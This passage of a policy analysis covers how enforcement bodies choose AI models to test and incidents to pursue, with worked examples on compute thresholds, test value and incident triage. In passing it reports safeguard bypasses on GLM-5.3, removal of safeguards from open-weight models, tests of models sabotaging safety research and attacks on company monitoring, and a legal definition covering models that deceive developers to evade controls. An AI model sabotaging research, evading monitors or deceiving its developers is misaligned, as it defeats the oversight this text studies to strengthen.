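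Complainants in Latvia and elsewhere have used the courts to make an agency explain itself. Dutch courts go further and let an authority set priorities only if it still enforces the law in some low-priority cases. The OECD also cites Waller, who argues that people should be able to appeal against any decision not to proceed. But courts review only the refusals that somebody has the money and legal standing to challenge. Markopolos had neither invested with Madoff nor lost money to him, so a right of appeal limited to victims would not have covered him.

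BIAC, the business group, supports court review when a decision affects a company's rights, and wants agencies to give more credit for closing cases. It cites research that found the European Commission had dropped about 20 percent of its formal investigations into the conduct of single companies without a finding. Companies under investigation benefit from closures, but the advice is still good, because an official who gets no credit for closing a weak case will keep working on it instead of pursuing better leads.

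A second official can review far more refusals than a court can. If an agency refuses 2,000 complaints a year and each review takes half an hour, checking them all would take 1,000 hours, or about seven staff-months. Spending two hours on each of the 100 that allege the most serious harm would take 200 hours. The second official should read the complaint before reading the first official's opinion, or they may just agree with it.

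### Officials who choose cases for their careers

The OECD's warning about officials who prefer prominent or safe cases draws on Schinkel, Tóth and Tuinstra (2019). A preference for safe cases can do the public a lot of harm.

Suppose an official can take one of two cases. One has a 90 percent chance of success and would save customers €10 million, so its expected value is €9 million. The other has a 30 percent chance and would save them €100 million, so its expected value is €30 million. If a win helps the official's career as much as a loss hurts it, the small case has a career value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the large one 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The official will take the small case, although the large one has more than three times the expected value for the public.

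An official who declines a large case in favor of a small one faces no penalty, because nobody counts the declined case as a loss. The official may sincerely believe that the small case is a better use of resources. An agency can weaken the incentive to choose small cases by having a panel make the choice and by judging officials on the quality of their decisions rather than on how many cases they win. Recording the estimated value of every serious case that officials decline also helps.

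### Auditing declined cases

An agency can estimate how often it refuses good complaints by reopening a random sample of the complaints it refused. Suppose it draws 100 of the 2,000 it refused in a year, and a separate team investigates each one far enough to judge whether it deserved a case. If the team finds four that did, the best estimate is 80 wrong refusals that year, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 200. If it finds none, there could still be up to 60.

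A small random sample of refused cases would probably miss a single enormous fraud such as Madoff's. The agency should therefore also review every refused case that involves an allegation of very severe harm, and report those results separately so that they don't distort the estimate from the sample.

An authority can also follow up on cases it declined to pursue without reopening them. A year or two later, staff can check whether the company has attracted more complaints, lost a lawsuit, or faced a case in another country. This takes little time but reveals only harm that somebody else has noticed.

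Outsiders should do some of the checking, because an agency has little reason to look hard for its own mistakes. The auditors who criticised the European Commission's market monitoring had access to internal files that no complainant could see. The Afghan leak shows that secret work can still be audited if some auditors have security clearance.

### How much to reveal

Companies also read an agency's published criteria, and some will look for breaches that it won't pursue. Brook and Cseres found disagreement about whether agendas deter companies. An agenda may deter breaches in the sectors it names, but it also gives companies there time to hide evidence, and companies in other sectors may feel safer. Greece's competition authority kept its agenda private for this reason, although it now publishes its points system in full.

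How easily companies can exploit an agency's published priorities depends on what the agency reveals. Australia's competition authority lists matters it is unlikely to pursue, including isolated, one-off events. A company can't easily exploit that exception, because a breach it repeats is no longer a one-off. By contrast, if an agency announced that it ignored any breach worth less than €100,000, a company could plan several breaches worth €90,000 each.

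Even a fixed threshold can be safe if the agency pursues some cases below it at random. Suppose a company would gain €50,000 from a small breach, and the fine would be €2 million. If the agency pursues one in 20 of these breaches, the expected fine is €100,000, which is enough to deter the company. If only half of such breaches reach the agency, the expected fine falls to €50,000, which only equals the gain, so the agency would have to pursue more than one in 20 of those it hears about.

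Slovakia's competition authority publishes four criteria for choosing cases but keeps the right to act in cases that don't meet them. This is a sensible minimum for any agency. An agency can publish its criteria and overall results while keeping the weights, exact thresholds and inspection plans secret. The case for secrecy weakens once a decision is a few years old, because the agency could then publish its reasons without helping anyone avoid an investigation.

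### What AI bodies publish about their choices

The European Commission came closest to publishing a selection rule for general-purpose models in its guidelines of July 2025. It said it would focus on whether companies that sign the code of practice keep to it. Companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The rule gives companies a reason to sign, but signing is weak evidence of how dangerous a company's model is. A signatory with a very capable model may need more attention than a non-signatory with a weak one. The 2026 regulation on procedure adds no selection rule.

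Brook and Cseres (2025), in *Competition Law Enforcement at a Crossroad*, describe a similar problem in digital markets, where authorities can use some of their new powers without finding a breach, so their choices escape many of the usual controls. Brook and Cseres recommend setting a regular agenda, adopting guidelines for choosing individual cases, and later checking the choices against criteria set in advance. The AI Office could do all three without a change in the law.

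EU product law requires every member state to write a market surveillance strategy at least every four years and to publish a summary. These strategies cover everything from toys to machinery, so they may contain little about AI. Many national AI authorities are also too new to have results to publish. They could begin by recording why they decline each complaint, because they won't be able to reconstruct those reasons later.

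In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its approach to testing. It said it would choose models based on their risk of harmful capabilities, judged partly by the computing power used in training, and on how widely available they were. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published evaluations of several models, including some from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Published evaluations show which models an institute tested, but not which ones it passed over.

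Both institutes could publish each year how many models they tested, how many they chose not to test, and how many they wanted to test but could not get adequate access to. Outsiders could then distinguish the institutes' choices from companies' refusals, and the institutes wouldn't have to name any company.

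## Which AI models to examine first

AI models appear faster than any public body can test them. Chinese companies released three models in two months, each stronger at hacking than the open-weight models before it: GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, Kimi K3 on 16 July and GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas a closed model is available only through services its developer controls. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) admitted in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it could not evaluate every released model. The AI Office, which has a similarly small staff, has the same problem.

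### Which models the institutes have tested

AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models not yet released. Both agencies publish only part of this work. The table shows some of the main published tests, taken from the publication lists of AISI and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

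| Published | Institute | Models | What the institute tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | CAISI | Several DeepSeek models | Capabilities and security |
| November 2025 | AISI | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased version of Opus 4.5 | Whether the models act against their users' intentions |
| Spring 2026 | AISI | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Hacking |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, software engineering, science, reasoning and mathematics |
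| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Capabilities and resistance to manipulation |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking |
| July 2026 | Both | Kimi K3 | Hacking |
| September 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking |
| September 2026 | AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised attacks in simulations |

Hacking is the most common topic on the list. AISI has also studied flattery, persuasion and whether chatbots admit to being AI, and in October 2026 it published two studies of biological models.

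All the CAISI-tested models in the table are Chinese, although most of the strongest models are American. This is partly because CAISI can download an open-weight model without permission but needs an agreement to test a closed one before release. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, both since updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Those agreements protect commercial secrets, which probably keeps many results private. CAISI also has a mandate to track international competition in AI, which gives it another reason to publish on Chinese models.

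An institute can run better tests when the developer consents. Developers often give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards or none, so its testers can measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. Without such access, testers have to use whatever access they can get. When the two institutes tested Kimi K3 before its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights, they could run only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, according to UK AISI / CAISI.

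The United States now has a second way to choose models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, requires the director of the National Security Agency to set a threshold on classified hacking tests. A model that scores above it becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a licensing requirement.

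A threshold based on measured hacking ability tracks the danger more closely than one based on a model's size, but it would leave out a model that is poor at hacking and good at helping someone make a pathogen. Outsiders also can't check how the government applies the threshold. The administration finalised the framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It has since refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

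Britain's system is voluntary too. In August its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended it but did not rule out a law on pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

### The AI Act's compute threshold

The AI Office starts from a list of models that is partly set by law. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which it is presumed to have if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, and 10²⁵ is ten million billion billion.

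Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training data

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model has 700 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 13 times the threshold. But many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If this one used 40 billion per token, training it would take 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption would not apply.

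Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters and the number of registered users (both mentioned in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026), the training data, the kinds of input and output, and benchmark results. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

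Designation matters especially for open-weight models. The Act excuses many open-source models from most documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

Training compute is a useful first filter because a developer can calculate it before training ends, so the Office can plan a test before the model is finished. It is also harder to dispute than a test score. However, the Office gets the figure from the developer, and the open letter to EU leaders summarised by Uuk asks the EU to build the capacity to verify declared compute.

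### What the threshold catches and misses

The threshold covers the big, expensive models that do many things well, including nearly all models with new abilities. It also covers models that no longer need much attention. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so GPT-4 is above the threshold, as are the best models of 2026, although it is far weaker than they are. The Commission can raise the threshold or add other measures, but a single number still can't rank the models above it.

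A model's abilities can change a lot without a new base model. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and attributed all its gains to further training. Yet Japan's AI safety institute found that it was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)). The Act counts the further training towards a model's total compute, but if both versions fall on the same side of the 10²⁵ threshold, the total gives the Office no reason to reassess the model.

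Computing power that a model uses after training doesn't count. AISI found that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more of it, so the same model can become more dangerous when someone spends more on running it.

Small specialist models are another gap. A model that designs proteins may need only a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations to train, and it may not count as general-purpose, in which case the AI Office can't designate it. In tests, AISI found that developers can make open protein models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data, but that someone who trains the model further might be able to undo this.

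### Signals that improve on compute

Measured capability is the most direct signal, but the result depends on who measures it. On DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI, using a set of tests it had fixed in advance, including some that are not public, found it level with one about eight months old. Developers want to look capable to customers, but they may want to look less capable when a high score would bring extra duties. An institute can avoid relying on their numbers by running a short automated test on every important new model and keeping its specialists for the ones that stand out. AISI describes its automated tests similarly, as broad but shallow tools that guide deeper work.

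The number of users matters most for harms that are small or rare in each conversation. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations does so 1,000 times a day if it has 100 million conversations a day. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface told Soares that ChatGPT and Gemini shape their users' thinking even when people know they are talking to AI. For biological weapons, the number of users is a poor guide because one capable attacker is enough.

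Some models are used only inside the company that developed them. They may write its code, run its experiments or help to train the next model, and no customer can complain about them. The AI Act's research exemption may also put some of this use outside the AI Office's reach, as in the dispute over the 2026 break-ins. An institute that has the developer's consent can examine more of it. AISI has tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and it has attacked the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally. Those attacks are useful tests because one monitoring system may cover several models.

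A developer's record can show how it is likely to handle its next model. An institute should look at whether the company gave access on time, described its tests honestly and fixed the problems testers found. It should treat evidence from the developer's competitors with care. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 percent of attempts and did not work on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Their result is a good reason to test Z.ai's next model early, and an institute could repeat the experiment at little cost.

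A change in capability since the last test is a better trigger for a new test than the time elapsed, although time is easy to record. GLM-5.3 came out only two months after GLM-5.2 and was much better at hacking. Kimi K2 Thinking was the strongest Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but CAISI found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which it had already tested. A maximum interval between tests is still worth having, because new tools and more computing power can make an old model more capable.

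### Open release and merger control

Open-weight models need to be tested before release. If a developer finds a flaw in a closed model after release, it can add a filter, block a user or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor its use. Even if the original version reliably refuses harmful requests, that gives little protection. NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

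Competition authorities face a similar deadline with mergers. Once two companies have combined their staff, factories and customer data, separating them is slow and expensive. The EU therefore makes companies notify the Commission of large mergers and wait for approval. It normally has 25 working days for a first look and 90 more for an in-depth investigation, so the Commission can clear most mergers quickly and concentrate on the few that might do serious harm.

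A completed merger is still easier to reverse than the open release of a model. Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, bought the cancer-test company Grail in 2021 while the European Commission was still reviewing the deal, and Grail became independent again in 2024. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Turnover thresholds also have gaps, much as compute thresholds do. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal fell below every threshold there, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the Commission had no power to review it.

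Under the AI Act, a provider has to notify the Commission about a model above the compute threshold, but it can release the model without approval and has no general duty to wait. The developer therefore largely decides how much time there is for testing before release, and the institutes have used that time unevenly.

| Model | Weights available | CAISI's assessment published |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July, a month after the weights |
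| Kimi K3 | Planned for 27 July 2026 at the latest | 23 July, four days before that date |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August 2026 | 17 September, about three weeks after the weights |

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it ran safety evaluations. An institute that wanted to influence the release had to test in those two weeks. CAISI may have shared results privately before publishing them, but it couldn't have stopped the release. The AI Office could use its emergency power to keep a model off the EU market, but it would need evidence within days. Even then, it could not remove copies that people had downloaded elsewhere.

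A late test still has some value, because defenders learn what attackers can now do. But if a model's weights are already public and defenders could not act on the results, the institute's time is better spent testing the next model to be released.

### Eight models and three testing slots

When an institute chooses which models to test, it should consider both how much harm it expects each model to do and whether anyone would act on the results. A test prevents harm only if somebody does something different because of it. The developer might delay the release or add a safeguard, the AI Office might order a correction, or a government might warn hospitals to update their software. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

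The value of a test is roughly:

Value = chance that the result changes a decision × harm that the new decision prevents

In the invented example below, an institute has time for three tests of equal length. Each model's expected harm is the harm the institute expects it to cause if nobody acts.

| Model | Expected harm (€m) | Chance that a test changes a decision | Harm prevented if it does (€m) | Value of the test (€m) |
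|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Leading chatbot, tested two months ago | 100 | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| B. New frontier model, due out next month | 80 | 25% | 160 | 40 |
| C. Open-weight model, public since last year | 70 | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| D. Open-weight model, due out in two weeks | 60 | 30% | 150 | 45 |
| E. Research agent, used only inside its developer | 40 | 40% | 80 | 32 |
| F. Companion chatbot with 50 million users | 30 | 35% | 40 | 14 |
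| G. Small model that designs proteins | 20 | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| H. Minor update of an office assistant | 10 | 5% | 20 | 1 |

Examining a model can prevent more harm than the institute had expected it to cause, because a bad result means the model is more dangerous than the institute had thought.

If the institute ranks the models by expected harm, it tests A, B and C, and the three tests are worth €55 million. If it ranks them by the chance that a test will change a decision, it tests E, F and D instead, and those tests are worth €91 million. B narrowly misses the second list, while A and C drop out because testing either would probably change nothing. The institute already knows from a recent test what A can do, and nobody can recall the copies of C.

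The chance of changing a decision isn't enough on its own either. The companion chatbot is on the second list because its developer would probably fix a problem, but the fix would prevent fairly little harm. When the institute multiplies that chance by the harm a change would prevent, it chooses D, B and E, worth €117 million.

The best list also depends on who does the testing, so two bodies that agree on every danger may be right to test different models. Suppose D's developer ignores the institute, and the chance of changing a decision falls from 30 to 5 percent. Testing D is then worth only €7.5 million, so the institute should test the companion chatbot instead. The AI Office could reasonably keep D at the top, because it can order the developer to act.

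All of these percentages would be hard to estimate. An institute could improve its estimates by writing down before each test which decision each result would lead to and who would make it. After 20 tests, it could compare these predictions with what happened. If testers can't name any decision that depends on a result, they should have a good scientific reason for running the test. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which can delay a useful model, so an institute should subtract the harm from such delays where it is large.

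### A few frontier developers or many models

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models, and not wait for a major incident. She said hacking could be a starting point, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because they had produced no visible warning.

The best argument for this approach is that new dangers usually appear in the strongest models first, so testing those models gives warning about the weaker ones that will catch up. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. By testing the leading closed model in April, an authority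 can tell defenders roughly what hacking abilities anyone may be able to download by the autumn.

Such estimates are still uncertain. AISI cautioned in July that its figures couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that April. By late September, Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks by itself, but Barry's measure implies that GLM-5.3 is somewhat weaker.

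One argument for broader coverage is that a weaker model may be more dangerous in practice. A leading closed model comes with monitoring and filters, but an attacker can remove both from an open-weight model. An open-weight model may also be very cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

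Low success rates are also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and repeated failed attacks on a real network might set off alarms.

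Widely used chatbots are another reason to examine a broad range of models, because testing the most capable model's hacking ability reveals little about whether an older model encourages a lonely teenager to rely on it. Defenders of a narrow focus can answer that complaints, lawsuits and national authorities will reveal some of this harm, whereas hardly anyone else can test whether a model helps with biological weapons. That argument is strong for visible harms but weak for slow changes in what people believe, because few users would notice or report them.

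Much of the disagreement depends on how far a result from one model applies to others. Findings about what the strongest models can do apply fairly well, because other models soon catch up, but findings about safeguards apply poorly, because each developer builds its own and they can be lost when a model is released openly. An institute should therefore spend most of its deep testing on new frontier models and on any open-weight model that is about to take the lead, preferably before release. It can give the rest a short automated test, with extra attention to safeguards and to products with many users, and test a model in depth if the result is surprising. Deep tests of a few randomly chosen models would show whether the short test is missing anything.

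Institutes could cover more models by dividing the work. CAISI, Japan's institute, Anthropic and Epoch AI all examined GLM-5.3's hacking ability within about two months. A second test is a useful check on the first, but an institute considering a fourth would probably learn more by testing a model that nobody has examined. Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU already belong to an international network that compares testing methods. If its members also shared their testing plans, they could agree, before a model's weights are released, which of them will test it.

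## Which AI incidents and complaints to act on first

Tests before release miss some failures, and a few failures happen during the tests. Authorities learn of these from complaints and from reports that the law requires companies to file. They then have to decide within days what to do, usually before anyone knows the cause.

### What companies must report, and by when

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers any malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

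- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to the national authority or, for systems it supervises, the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
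| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
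| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models, to a new state office | 72 hours |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the full text of the first rule. A provider must report as soon as it finds that its system probably caused the incident, and the first report may be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also tell the Commission about every serious incident immediately, even if it takes no action itself.

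This duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the AI Omnibus, postponed three sections of the rules on high-risk systems but not Article 73. However, one of those sections defines which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 will have little effect until December 2027. The law firm Pinsent Masons accordingly lists incident reporting among the high-risk duties. Even then, systems already on the market will mostly be exempt unless their providers significantly change the design.

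For now, most mandatory reports to the AI Office will probably come from providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company that follows the code also sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission's form has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so officials should check whether a report is a follow-up before they count it as a new incident.

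SB 53 has a much narrower definition. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

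New York's definitions are similar. An AI agent that breaks into a company and injures nobody could therefore count as a serious incident in Europe but not in either state.

The European threshold for reporting isn't entirely clear either. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about the RubyGems security incident, although it was in contact with the AI Office about it. But according to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, OpenAI did file a different report that the Act may not have required.

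The deadlines also depend on when a company learns of an incident, so poor monitoring gives it more time. The code of practice is meant to limit this. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign it must look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users a clear way to report them.

### Seven questions for every new report

An official can ask the same questions about a company's report, a customer's complaint or a newspaper story.

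| Question | What to do if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the law cover it? | Note which rule applies and who enforces it |
| 2. Is the harm continuing? | Contact the company the same day |
| 3. Will the harm be hard to undo? | Act before dealing with harm that the company can correct later |
| 4. Are many people or systems exposed? | Assign more staff |
| 5. Could it happen with other models? | Ask other providers about it |
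| 6. Could evidence disappear? | Ask for or order its preservation the same day |
| 7. Is another authority better placed? | Pass the report on and confirm that someone has accepted it |

The legal question comes first because it determines what the authority can do. If the answer is no or unclear, the official should still go through the other questions. The FCA's telephone staff stopped at the legal question when callers warned of fraud at London Capital & Finance, and they did not pass the warnings on.

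The authority should ask whether the harm is continuing and how much a day's delay would add to it. Delay may cause no further harm after a terrible accident that is over, while a small fault in a widely used product harms more people every hour. The authority should also ask for proof that the harm has stopped, because a company that wants its case given low priority has a reason to say it has.

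When two problems otherwise look equally urgent, an authority should act first on the one whose harm is harder to reverse. Suppose one AI system wrongly refuses 100 loans a day, and another publishes 100 fake nude images of real people a day. After ten days, the bank can reconsider the 1,000 applications, although some applicants will have suffered in the meantime. Nobody can reliably recall 1,000 images that strangers have copied, so the authority should deal with the images first.

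The fourth question is how many people are exposed, including those who have not been hurt yet. Officials should also count products, since a fault in one model may affect hundreds of them.

AI developers use similar training methods and tests, so whether a problem could occur with other models matters more for AI than for most products. If a common training method caused the problem, the authority should ask every large developer about it, whereas a spelling mistake in one company's settings file only needs to be corrected by that company.

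Evidence about AI failures is easily lost. act legal explains that the relevant information is often scattered, and that companies may overwrite it before they notice the incident. A company may also destroy evidence by fixing the fault. Article 73 therefore says that providers of high-risk systems must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. For other systems, the best compromise is to save a copy of the model and its logs before installing the fix. Under the AI Omnibus, the AI Office can order companies to keep data about the AI systems that the Office supervises.

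This question comes sixth because an official has to understand the incident to know which records matter. The delay is harmless if the official can answer the whole list in less than an hour.

Another authority may have better powers or more expertise than the one that received the report. If an AI medical device kills a patient, the manufacturer reports the death under medical-device law, because for those devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. But a case can get lost in a transfer, as the confusion between BaFin and FREP over Wirecard showed. The first authority should keep the report open until a named official elsewhere has accepted it.

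The answers about continuing harm, reversibility and evidence determine how soon to act, while those about exposure and recurrence determine how many staff to assign. A single priority score would mix urgency with staffing needs, even though some incidents need a phone call within the hour and no further work, and others can wait until Monday but need ten people for a year.

### Why a near miss can outrank an injury

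A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Suppose an authority receives two reports on the same day. In one, a cooking assistant's bad advice caused a serious burn, and its developer has removed the faulty feature. In the other, an AI agent that orders drugs for a hospital requested ten times the right dose, but a pharmacist noticed.

Investigating the near miss at the hospital could prevent more injuries than investigating the burn, even though the burn was worse and nobody was hurt at the hospital. The developer has already removed the cause of the burn, so investigating it would prevent few injuries. Suppose, though, that 200 hospitals use the agent, it makes an error like the near miss about once a year in each, and pharmacists catch 95 percent of these errors. About 200 × 5% = 10 patients a year would then receive a dangerous dose, and investigating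 the near miss could prevent those ten injuries.

An authority should ask what kept a near miss from causing harm. If an automatic dose limit blocked the order as designed, and would do so every time, the report is mostly good news. If a pharmacist caught the error only by happening to look twice, the same error could harm the next patient.

Near misses are easy to overlook because the reporting rules are triggered by harm. Under the code of practice, companies are asked to report patterns in near misses only as part of the report on a serious incident, and they can leave them out of the first report. There is no deadline for reporting a near miss that isn't linked to a serious incident. Authorities will have to rely on voluntary reports, and companies will send few if reporting usually gets them investigated.

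### When small reports add up to one case

Suppose 36 people in nine countries complain that a chatbot gave them another customer's address. The complaints concern 12 products, each from a different company, and each national authority receives four complaints. Each authority could reasonably treat its four as minor errors by small companies.

But all 12 products run on the same model, and every complaint dates from the week after an update. So the 36 small matters probably come from one fault in one model, which is a case for the AI Office. Nobody can see this pattern unless every authority records the product, the model and version it runs on, what went wrong, and when. Few users know which model a product runs on, so the authority has to ask the company that sells it.

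The duty to inform the Commission covers only serious incidents, so it doesn't bring these complaints together. National authorities could share a simple monthly table of minor complaints without names or personal details. This would take much less work than 12 separate investigations.

Grouping reports can also mislead officials. Twenty complaints prompted by one newspaper story may describe a single incident, while a company that follows the code can put several similar incidents in one report. A broad label such as "harmful advice" would combine unrelated faults. Officials should therefore group reports by likely cause and count the separate incidents in each group.

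### Borrowing the reporting ratio from drug safety

Drug regulators also receive reports without knowing how many people had the same problem and stayed silent. One of their tools is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, which Evans, Waller and Davis described in a 2001 paper. It compares how large a share of one product's reports concern a particular problem with the share for all other products:

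PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports about the problem with this product, and b is the number of other reports about the product. For all other products combined, c is the number of reports about the problem, and d is the number of other reports.

Of 55 British reports on the antibiotic rifabutin, 41 mentioned uveitis, an inflammation of the eye. That share was almost 600 times the share for other drugs, about 0.13 percent, which made the link easy to see.

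The table below applies the method to 5,000 invented complaints about chatbots.

| | Dangerous medical advice | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 24 | 176 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | 144 | 4,656 | 4,800 |

PRR = (24 ÷ 200) ÷ (144 ÷ 4,800) = 12% ÷ 3% = 4

Evans and colleagues suggested looking more closely at a drug when there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2 and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers depart from what chance alone would usually produce. Chatbot A passes easily, with a chi-squared of about 45.

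Suppose the most popular chatbot in the other group has 3,000 complaints, 90 of them about medical advice. Medical advice makes up 3 percent of its complaints, compared with 3.9 percent for all the other chatbots including A, so its PRR is about 0.8. An official who only counted complaints would investigate it before A, even though it has many complaints about medical advice mainly because it has many complaints overall.

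The ratio can mislead because only some users report problems, and they don't choose at random what to report. It can therefore change even when a chatbot is as dangerous as before. If a newspaper article about chatbot A prompts 24 more people to report old cases of dangerous advice, the PRR rises to 7.1. If A's price rises instead and 600 customers complain about it, dangerous advice makes up only 24 of 800 complaints, so the PRR drops to 1 and the warning disappears.

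A chatbot that is unusually bad in every way can also look normal, because the ratio compares only the mix of complaints. Harms that few people report also stay hidden. The recruitment program in the earlier example would be expected to draw 2.5 complaints, so it would fall short of the three-report minimum more often than not.

Authorities can reduce some of these errors by excluding complaints about prices and by comparing complaints from the weeks before and after a news story. A high PRR is then a good reason to read the complaints and test the chatbot. It doesn't prove that the chatbot causes more harm than others, and a chatbot with a low PRR may still be harmful.

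### Three events from 2026

The table gives rough answers to the seven questions for three real events, based on what was known soon after each became public.

| Question | Break-in at Hugging Face | Sexualised images made with Grok | False tip to the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by law? | Disputed under the AI Act | Yes, but not yet banned by the AI Act | Probably not a serious incident |
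| Continuing? | The break-in was over, but the cause might not be | Yes | No |
| Hard to undo? | Partly | Yes | No |
| Many exposed? | One platform and its customers | Millions of users and anyone with a photo online | One police website |
| Other models? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence at risk? | Yes, mostly held by OpenAI | Yes, mostly held by X and xAI | Yes, about two months old when Anthropic found it |
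| Another authority? | Data-protection and cybersecurity authorities for the victim | Platform and data-protection regulators, police | Local police for the tip itself |

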